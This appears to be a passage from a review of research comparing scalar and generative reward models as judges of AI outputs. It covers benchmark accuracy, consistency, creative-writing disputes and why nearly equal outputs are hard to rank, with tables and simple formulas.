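The scalar judges were more accurate on pairs from the training source, and the generative judges on the rest. The first result is weaker because the Unified-Feedback test set has only 1,000 pairs, so a gap of 2.5 points could be luck, though a similar gap appears with both base models. The generative judges' lead of about 6 points on RewardBench is too large to be luck. However, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that RewardBench contains superficial clues to the better answer. In its mathematics pairs, for instance, the correct and incorrect answers use different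 formatting, so a judge can score well by noticing the format.

The two kinds of judge also train on nearly the same loss. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the numbers that the generative judge computes for the letters "A" and "B" before it turns them into probabilities. If only these two letters count, the probability of "A" is $\sigma(z_A - z_B)$. When A is the better response, training therefore minimizes $-\log\sigma(z_A - z_B)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $z_A$ and $z_B$ in place of the scores. This makes the form of the loss unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. But the generative judge also reads both responses together and keeps the language modelling head, which the scalar judge replaces. Wang, Gan and colleagues favor the first of these differences as the explanation. They suggest that a prompt followed by two responses is harder to learn from, so the judge is less likely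 to overfit by learning details of the training pairs that don't carry over to others. Training a scalar judge that reads both responses together on the same pairs would help test this.

A small change to training can also close part of the gap. Training the 8-billion-parameter scalar judge to keep predicting text while it learned to score raised its accuracy to 77.4% on RewardBench and 79.7% on HHH-Alignment, and its 72.7% on Unified-Feedback was the best result of any judge tested. The change isn't a dependable fix, though, because it made the 3-billion-parameter scalar judge worse on all three test sets.

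GRAM, the judge that the paper proposes, is more accurate than all of these on data from outside its training source. Its larger version scores 85.1% on RewardBench and 85.4% on HHH-Alignment. GRAM first learns to write pairs of responses without seeing which is better, then learns to choose between them. The scalar judges had no equivalent of that first stage, so GRAM's scores are poor evidence of how generative and scalar judges differ in accuracy.

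### The same data with a reasoning model underneath

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained scalar and generative judges on the same subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference, but with different base models. They built the scalar judges from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They first tried to build the generative judges from the same model, using an approach like DeepSeek-GRM's, but failed. They succeeded with a related 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length before answering.

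The judges were tested on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, where they must pick the correct response to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response is longer or has more elaborate formatting, so a judge that tends to score long answers higher will do badly.

| Training data | Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
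|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and code | scalar | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| General, science and code | generative | 73.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual | scalar | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Multilingual | generative | 77.2 | 91.9 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| All | scalar | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
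| All | generative | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

The generative judges' higher overall scores on RM-Bench come from mathematics, where they lead by 8 to 10 points, and code, where they lead by 5 to 9. The two kinds score about the same on safety. With multilingual training data, the scalar judge leads by 9 points on chat and by almost 5 on hard pairs.

The base model is at least as likely as the written critiques to explain the gains in mathematics and code. A model trained to reason should be better at checking a calculation, and the main comparison has no scalar judge built from that model. DeepSeek's generative judges, which started from an ordinary base model, did worse than the scalar ones on problems of this type. Writing a critique probably helps only if the judge can solve the problem, or at least follow the solution.

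The choice of training data had effects just as large. Wang and colleagues looked at how response length affected the two specialized scalar judges, which had the same architecture and base model. When both responses were short, each judge picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong response was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the judge trained on the three English subsets and to 78.3% for the one trained on multilingual data.

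Training on the combined subsets lowered the scalar judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.7% to 68.9% and raised the generative judge's from 73.4% to 75.1%. With 32 votes, the generative judge trained on the combined subsets reached 78.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative judges work better with data that reflect different standards. They estimate that a single generative judgement takes over 100 times as much computation as a scalar score.

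### What scalar models gain from more data

In 2025, the company Skywork AI took the opposite approach. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and put their effort into the training data. They assembled 40 million preference pairs, selected 26 million of them, and trained eight scalar models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares two of these models with an earlier Skywork model and with three generative judges by other teams:

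| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (earlier) | scalar | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | scalar | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
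| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, filtered votes | generative | 90.4 | – | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | – | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | generative | 93.3 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | generative | 90.9 | – | – | – | 69.8 | 83.9 | – |

The smallest new model beats the earlier one on five of the seven benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model beats DeepSeek-GRM on every benchmark where both have scores, including RMB, where DeepSeek's own scalar models did badly. On RM-Bench it is about level with generative judges four to nine times its size. NVIDIA's generative judges do a little better, with best scores before voting of 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. The table shows that a scalar model can do well on these tasks, but it can't isolate the effect of the kind of judge because size, base model and data also vary.

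Skywork's scalar models learned partly from the verdicts of generative judges, which further complicates the comparison. In eight rounds, human annotators checked a small set of pairs with the help of search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decisions themselves. After each round, the team looked for unlabeled pairs similar to those that the current reward model got wrong. Several large language models then labeled these by voting, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, language models and reward models did all the checking. The scalar models' success therefore suggests that a small scalar model can reproduce generative judges' verdicts with little compute, but it is weaker evidence about whether scalar models would win if people had labeled everything.

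Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared 31 open reward models across benchmarks. Once a model scored about 80% on RewardBench, a higher score there no longer reliably meant a higher score on the other benchmarks. The earlier Skywork model, for example, scored 93.1% on RewardBench but 64.7% on RM-Bench.

### Long responses and reasoning

For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 existing judges on responses that average about 3,000 tokens. In four of the five subsets, the judge picks the best of four responses. In the fifth, which covers reasoning, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem.

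Their finding that generative judges are more accurate on reasoning, with scores over 90%, holds for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 90.2%. The next-best generative judge, Claude Opus 4, scored 80.1%, and the best scalar model, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 3 billion parameters, scored 78.7%. Most of the other scalar models scored between 65% and 73%. Huang and colleagues argue that a judge without written reasoning can use only statistical features of the text, which limits it to about 70%, but the small Skywork model scored well above that.

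They also conclude that scalar models do better overall, but this too needs qualifying. The same Skywork model came first with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 with 74.6%. It leads because of the question-answering subset, where it scored 87.5% and no model outside the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored above 61.1%. On the other four subsets, GPT-4.1 averages about 77% and the Skywork model about 72%. Scalar models do look good for their size, since most of the leading ones have between 3 and 70 billion parameters and compete with the largest commercial systems. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for every subset except reasoning, so accuracy on those subsets means agreement with those two models. Supplying labels did not give GPT-4o much of an advantage as a judge, since it scored 60.9%.

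How Huang and colleagues asked for a verdict affected accuracy more than the kind of judge did. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 73.6% of the time when it saw all the responses and chose one, but 40.8% when it rated them separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 69.0% to 29.2%. Accuracy fell mainly because these judges often gave tied ratings, which counted as errors. Smaller generative judges trained to compare two responses had trouble comparing four, and one gave an unusable answer 68.8% of the time.

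In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues inserted a factual error or a harmful passage into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and a harmless equivalent into a copy of each response. GPT-4o became less accurate at telling the two apart as the responses got longer, and it most often missed errors in the middle. Length affected a scalar Skywork model less, although it detected errors near the end more often than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues also trained both kinds of judge on pairs of different lengths. The length of the training responses made little difference to the scalar judges' performance, but the generative judges did better after training on longer responses.

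They take this to mean that scalar models generalize better, which seems to contradict the GRAM experiment. But Huang and colleagues varied the length of the training responses, whereas Wang, Gan and colleagues tested judges on pairs from new sources. A judge could handle one change well and the other badly.

### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

A judge also has to consider what a particular user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with sets of four responses to the same task that differ in style, such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models wrote a separate request to match each response. In a set explaining armed robbery, the short, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one fits a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request comes in three wordings with the same meaning.

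Zhou and Li measured how often a judge preferred the matching response to another, how often it ranked the matching response first of four, and how often it ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same order for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
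| Qwen3-235B, scores each separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The scalar model and the best generative judge are equally accurate, but the scalar model is more than three times as consistent. The comparison isn't matched, because the scalar model has 8 billion parameters and was trained extensively as a judge, while Qwen3-235B is a general language model, almost 30 times as large, that received only instructions. The last two rows suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from ranking four responses at once, since the same model is far more consistent, though much less accurate, when it scores them separately.

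A judge that always puts the right response first still fails the consistency measure if it swaps the third and fourth, even though a request for a legal definition, for example, may give little basis for ordering the three unsuitable responses. But a judge that ignored the request altogether would always give the same order and get a perfect consistency score, with a pairwise accuracy of exactly 50%. High consistency is useful only in a judge that is also accurate, and on this benchmark even the best judges choose the wrong response about half the time when given four.

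### The conflict over creative writing

The sharpest disagreement between studies concerns fiction, poetry and similar writing. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, present WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated check removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least 1 point apart. These are the accuracies of the seven reward models:

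| Judge | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

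Ying and colleagues report that scalar models average 52.7%, close to chance, while generative models reach 81.8%. They conclude that judging creative quality may require written reasoning. The table doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 81.8% comes from one model in one language. In English, the second-best generative model is only as accurate as the best scalar one. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B beats another generative RM-R1 model of the same size by 25 points, so something other than being generative must account for most of its success. One of the four scalar models, AceMath, specializes in mathematics. Its English results are identical to those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

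Reasoning did not help the general language models in the same study either. The fourteen models used as judges, several of them with extended reasoning, averaged 53.9% accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, scored highest, at 68.7%.

*LitBench* found a different result. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories that people had written in response to prompts on Reddit, and used readers' upvotes as the label. They trained judges on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 pairs of more recent stories. The best scalar judge and the best generative judge that named a winner without explanation both agreed with the readers' choice 78% of the time. Generative judges that first wrote out their reasoning agreed 72% of the time, slightly less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73% with no training on the stories.

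Domain shift, a difference between the training pairs and the test pairs, could explain much of the conflict. Fein and colleagues trained and tested their judges on stories from the same forum, while Ying and colleagues tested existing models on pairs unlike their training data. The GRAM experiment is consistent with this explanation, since its scalar judges were at least as accurate as its generative judges on familiar pairs and less accurate on unfamiliar ones. But its generative judges led by only 1 to 6 points on unfamiliar pairs, far less than the 29 points between the scalar average and RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Domain shift also doesn't explain why the other two RM-R1 models gained so little.

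Results on two other benchmarks suggest that scalar models are not generally weak at judging writing. On the writing tasks in RMGAP, the best scalar model scored 67.7% on pairs and the best of the small generative judges scored 62.4%. On those in *Long-form RewardBench*, the best scalar model scored 83.1% and the best generative one 79.4%. However, both benchmarks measure something slightly different from WritingPreferenceBench. RMGAP tests whether a text has the style the user asked for, and the labels in *Long-form RewardBench* come from language models that graded each text against a list of criteria, so a judge could do well on both without being able to recognize an original story.

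The way the pairs were built is another possible explanation. Ying and colleagues removed texts with obvious faults and argue that today's reward models have mainly learned to detect such faults, which would leave a judge little to go on. But when Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from LitBench, they found that the losing stories did not usually suffer from bad grammar or incoherence either. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. A scalar model can evidently learn to rank stories by something other than errors if its training pairs reward it.

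Upvotes are a noisy measure of quality, so LitBench depends on careful filtering. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer, and they balanced the pairs so that longer stories won half the time. To test whether the filtering mattered, they trained the same small scalar model on several versions of the data. With 395,000 pairs that ignored posting times, its accuracy levelled off at about 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that took account of posting times but not length, it reached about 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. The much smaller filtered set gave better results than either.

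Written reasoning may have reduced accuracy in LitBench because Fein and colleagues trained the judges to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues had already found imitation to be a poor way to teach a judge. Accuracy also rose with model size, to 74% for the largest judges that wrote explanations, and each judge gave only one verdict per pair, so voting could not improve accuracy. A fairer test would train a scalar judge and a reasoning judge from the same base model on the same story pairs, using reinforcement learning for the reasoning judge, and then run both on LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench.

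## How far does accuracy fall when two outputs are nearly equal?

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-5 chose the better response 94.1% of the time when the quality gap was large, but only 66.3% of the time when it was small.

The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses of similar quality, written by Llama models, and a fifth that was deliberately bad. Every response had a reference score between 0 and 1. The gap is the difference between two responses' scores.

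Landesberg reports that accuracy rose steadily with the gap, but doesn't define a "small" gap or give the number of pairs in each band. The two figures may cover only the 3,662 pairs described below. The reference scores came from an earlier data release, and Landesberg doesn't say whether people or a model assigned them. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better on both close and distant pairs.

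### When pointwise scores are tied

Landesberg also had GPT-5 score each response separately from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so it often gave both responses in a pair the same one:

| GPT-5's method | Ties | Accuracy when it named a winner | Accuracy with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

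Of the roughly 4,200 pairs with tied scores, 3,662 had different reference scores, so one response should have won. When GPT-5 judged the two responses together, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores had missed. This accuracy was well above the 66.3% for small gaps, which suggests that many of the tied pairs were not very close. A tie is weak evidence that two responses are equally good when the judge uses so few scores.

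Overall accuracy in the same data depends heavily on the mix of pairs. With pointwise scores and ties excluded, GPT-5 was right on 67.6% of pairs of similar responses, 98.2% of pairs that included the bad response, and 88.2% of all pairs combined. For each prompt, the four similar responses make six pairs with one another and four with the bad response. About two-thirds of the six end in ties and drop out, so pairs with the bad response outnumber the remaining similar pairs by about two to one. When ties get half credit instead, accuracy on the similar pairs is 55.2%.

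On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg compared how five other judges scored the four similar responses:

| Judge | Ties | Accuracy when it named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 60.4% |

GPT-5.2 was no more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 when it named a winner, but it named one almost twice as often. If a coin toss settled the ties, GPT-5.2 would be right about 70% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 61%.

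Ties matter in best-of-N sampling because the system must still pick one answer. GPT-5's pointwise scores identified the best of the four similar responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The selected responses achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. On the 7,000 pairs, switching to pairwise judging raised this share from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of those pairs were easy because they included a bad response. But in a small test on 40 prompts, where GPT-5 compared every pair among four responses, pairwise judging achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement, against 79.8% with pointwise scores.

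### Pairs one rating point apart

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of pairs and a clearly defined small gap, but its judges assessed people's feelings about news, not the quality of chatbot responses. In its dataset, iNews, British participants rated their reactions to news posts from 1 to 7 for arousal (how calm or activated they felt), dominance (how controlled or in control) and valence (how negative or positive). The researchers gave language models a screenshot of each post and a profile of the participant, and had them judge the reaction.

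The models judged the reactions both pointwise, with direct scores from 1 to 7, and pairwise, by deciding which of two was stronger. Each comparison involved either one person's reactions to two posts or two people's reactions to one post. Shi and colleagues collected verdicts on 232,009 pairs and converted them into a score for each reaction with Elo, a rating system devised for chess players. They then checked how often the scores put two reactions in the same order as the participants' own ratings, with half credit for ties. The 4,897 reactions make about 12 million pairs, and the test used all those with different human ratings. These are the percentages of agreement:

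| Method | Judge | Arousal, all pairs | Arousal, one point apart | Dominance, all pairs | Dominance, one point apart | Valence, all pairs | Valence, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-5.4 | 68.3 | 61.2 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 75.5 | 65.6 |
| Direct | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 68.5 | 60.6 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 76.5 | 66.4 |
| Pairwise | GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 66.9 |
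| Pairwise | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.6 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 66.6 | 76.5 | 66.3 |
| Pairwise | Five judges, by vote | 70.6 | 63.4 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 78.5 | 68.1 |

Agreement on pairs one point apart was about 7 or 8 points lower than on all pairs for arousal and dominance, and about 10 points lower for valence. The drop was almost the same for every judge and both methods. Pairwise judging usually raised agreement, but by about as much on all pairs as on close ones. The table understates the difference between close and distant pairs, because "all pairs" includes those one point apart.

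Shi and colleagues emphasize that the five-judge vote beat direct scoring by 1.7 to 4.9 points on the close pairs. Part of that gain comes from using five models. With GPT-5.4 alone, the pairwise method added 1.2 to 3.8 points. Gemini-3.5-Flash gained 2.7 points on arousal and 3.7 on dominance, but nothing on valence. Most pairs in the test also combine different people and different posts. No judge compared these pairs directly, so their order comes only from the Elo scores.

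A wide gap helps only if the judge can assess the quality being compared. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), six models guessed which of two medical exam questions was harder. Accuracy generally rose with the difference in measured difficulty. Gemma 4 31B exceeded 80% on the widest gaps, but Gemma 3 27B stayed close to chance on one of the two exams tested, even at moderate gaps.

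### Verdicts that change with the order or the run

Some studies track how often a judge contradicts itself. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues asked four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) which of two passages better answered a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages from 0 to 3. For each query, the researchers sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and sampled 20 pairs from each combination of two groups. The models judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to pick one passage each time. The researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

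Ties became more common as the grades got closer. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable, the only combination for which the paper gives a rate, nearly a third of the pairs were ties. Over all three combinations, the tie rate was between 30% and 45%, depending on the model and the set of queries. (The lowest published figure is 24%, but this is probably a misprint for 30%, since that model's correct, wrong and tied pairs otherwise add up to only 94%.) When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, so inconsistent choices were much more common than consistent choices of the wrong passage.

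*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) covers the extreme case of no gap at all. Its test includes 60 pairs of answers with different wording that meet the same number of requirements on a checklist. Three judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the right verdict every time:

| Judge | Verdicts that named a winner | Pairs where the same answer won twice | Pairs where the same position won twice | Pairs with a winner in one order only | Pairs tied in both orders |
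|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Llama model | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges declared a tie whenever the two texts were identical, so they could follow the instruction. When the wording differed, the Llama model's verdict almost always depended on which answer came first. Qwen2.5-14B's verdict depended on the order in about half the pairs, but in 27 pairs it preferred the same answer in both orders. Some of those choices may be reasonable, since two answers can meet the same requirements and differ in clarity. Qwen2.5-32B looks much better, but a judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on these pairs. To catch such judges, the test also includes pairs whose answers differ by one to five requirements.

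*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of answers. Each pair contained one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o, chosen so that both were good. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the order of the answers randomized, and also scored each answer separately 50 times on a ten-point scale. The average scores for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4. Within a pair, the mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.36 points when GPT-4.1-mini was.

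The pairwise verdicts still often changed between runs. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that disagreed with the judge's most common verdict on a pair, averaged 13.6%. For each judge, only 8 of the 29 pairs had a flip rate above 20%, and the median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie, so the most common verdict didn't need a majority. Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling, lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

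Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can produce winners where there is little real difference. The flipping verdicts support this for the unstable pairs, but the statistical test is weaker evidence, because it only found no significant difference between the scores of all the first answers and those of all the second answers. If GPT-4o's answer is better in one pair and GPT-4o-mini's is better in another, the two differences cancel out, even though each pair has a clear winner.

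The stable pairs are hard to interpret too. If a judge gives the same verdict 48 times out of 50, its verdicts may reflect a real difference in quality that the scores don't show because they cluster near the top of the scale. Position bias could also explain the result, because the paper uses the letter A both for GPT-4o-mini's answer and for the answer in first position. The pairs have no labels for the better answer, so the experiment measures consistency and not accuracy. It also has no pairs with large quality gaps for comparison, though *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency that researchers measure in judges.

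### Scalar models and the strength of preference

For scalar models, the most direct figures come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chatbots. Meta's raters chose the better of two responses and stated how much better it was. The company trained one scalar model to judge helpfulness and another to judge safety, using a loss that asked for a wider score difference where raters stated a stronger preference. It then tested both models on both kinds of pair. The test sets contained 1,000 pairs from each batch of ratings, but the report doesn't give the number in each category. These are the accuracies:

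| Test pairs | Scalar model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety | helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

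Accuracy falls at every step in all four rows and ends only 2 to 5 points above guessing. Suitable training made a large difference on distant pairs but almost none on the closest ones. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model led the safety model by 16 points in the "significantly better" category but by only 2.5 in the lowest category. The overall accuracies are close to those for "slightly better", so the test sets must have contained many close pairs.

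Part of the fall comes from less consistent labels, since Meta's raters also agreed with one another less often when responses were similar. Meta's researchers were not very concerned about the low accuracy on close pairs because they thought accuracy on distinct responses mattered most for improving the chatbot.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used scalar models rather than raters to estimate the strength of preference. They trained ten scalar models on the same human preference data from Anthropic, each in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the other response from the score of the one raters preferred, and averaged the difference over the ten models. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other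 asks what kind of program the user is looking for. On average, the models scored the two responses almost equally, with a difference of 0.003.

The researchers then sorted a separate set of pairs by this lead, divided it into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them as well. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the largest leads, but on only 54.4% of those with leads near zero. Agreement was lowest, at 16.4%, in the group where the ten models scored the response that raters had rejected much higher than the one they had preferred. Since GPT-4 usually preferred the rejected response too, many of the labels in this group were probably wrong, rather than close calls.

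The close pairs were also of little use as training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by lead and trained a new scalar model on each. Models trained on the groups with leads around zero judged about 50% of the test pairs correctly, the same as guessing, and those trained on the two groups with the lowest leads did worse.

None of these studies reports the accuracy of both a scalar and a generative judge on the same pairs, split by the size of the gap. Two come close. *Llama 2* includes GPT-4 as a generative judge on the same test sets, but gives only its overall accuracy, 58.1% on safety and 58.6% on helpfulness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used scalar models and GPT-4 on the same pairs, but they sorted the pairs by the scalar models' own scores. Because of this grouping, the average of the ten models agrees with the label on every pair with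 a positive lead and on none with a negative one, so their results can't show how the accuracy of scalar models changes with the gap.

Separate studies find that scalar and generative judges are both less accurate on close pairs, but their figures aren't comparable. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on small gaps and Meta's helpfulness model scored 54.7% on its closest pairs, but the first figure relies on differences between reference scores and the second on raters' choice of words such as "negligibly better". The two models are also about two years apart. Newer scalar models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 have higher benchmark scores, but those benchmarks mostly group pairs by subject rather than by quality gap, so the gains may come largely from pairs with large gaps.

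## Why are nearly equal outputs hard to rank?

A judge can do badly on close pairs because of its own mistakes or because of the labels. If raters were divided over which output was better, even a perfect judge would disagree with many of their labels, whether it is scalar, semi-scalar or generative. In some pairs neither output is better, so any verdict that names a winner is wrong. Other causes of error, such as coarse scores and position bias, depend on how the judge works.

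### The limit set by noisy labels

Suppose that raters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and that a judge knows the true score of every output. The judge always picks the output with the higher score. A single rater picks the same output with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores, so the perfect judge agrees with one rater's label only that often. Using the majority vote of three raters as the label raises the limit a little:

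| Gap in true scores | Perfect judge's agreement with one rater | Perfect judge's agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |

At a quality gap of 2, a majority of three raters favors the better output more than 95% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, reaching the same rate takes about 270 raters, far more than developers would pay for.

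The helpfulness model in *Llama 2* agreed with 54.7% of the labels on its closest pairs. A perfect judge would do no better at a gap of 0.2, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the model or the labels caused the disagreement.

Real judges also make mistakes of their own. Let $q$ be the share of labels that name the better output and $a$ the share of pairs on which the judge does. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

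$$\text{measured accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

With 60% of labels right and a judge that is right 90% of the time, both are right on 54% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so the measured accuracy is 58%. The same judge looks very different with better labels:

| Share of labels that are right | Judge right 70% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 54% | 55% |
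| 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 95% | 68% | 86% | 95% |

Noisy labels hide differences between judges. When 60% of labels are right, a judge that picks the better output 90% of the time scores only 4 points higher than one that picks it 70% of the time. A test on a few hundred close pairs could easily miss that difference.

The assumption that raters and judges make independent errors often fails. If raters tend to pick the longer output and the judge has the same bias, they will agree on many pairs where both are wrong. A judge that reproduced every label would score 100% even if only 60% of the labels were right. A judge trained on the raters' own labels can easily learn such biases, so higher measured accuracy on close pairs does not always mean that the judge has improved.

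*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, illustrates the practical limit on a judge's accuracy. Five designers voted on each pair, and on average a designer agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. A judge with 75% accuracy on these pairs would match a typical designer, even though the score might look mediocre.

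Label noise limits measured accuracy more strictly than it limits what a judge can learn. A model trained on many similar pairs can pick up the right order even if each label is barely better than a coin toss, because the errors partly cancel out. But it needs more data as the gap narrows. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the size of the margin between outputs is one of two factors that determine how many comparisons a model needs to learn the scores. (The other is how well the comparisons link the outputs to one another.)

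### When raters want different things

Raters may disagree about two nearly equal outputs because each is better in a different way. Suppose answer A scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while answer B scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, both average 7. A rater who gives accuracy 60% of the weight prefers A by 7.4 to 6.8, and one who gives it 40% prefers B by 7.2 to 6.6. If A were better on both criteria, it would win under any weights. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't represent this source of disagreement, because it treats a split vote as random variation around a single true order.

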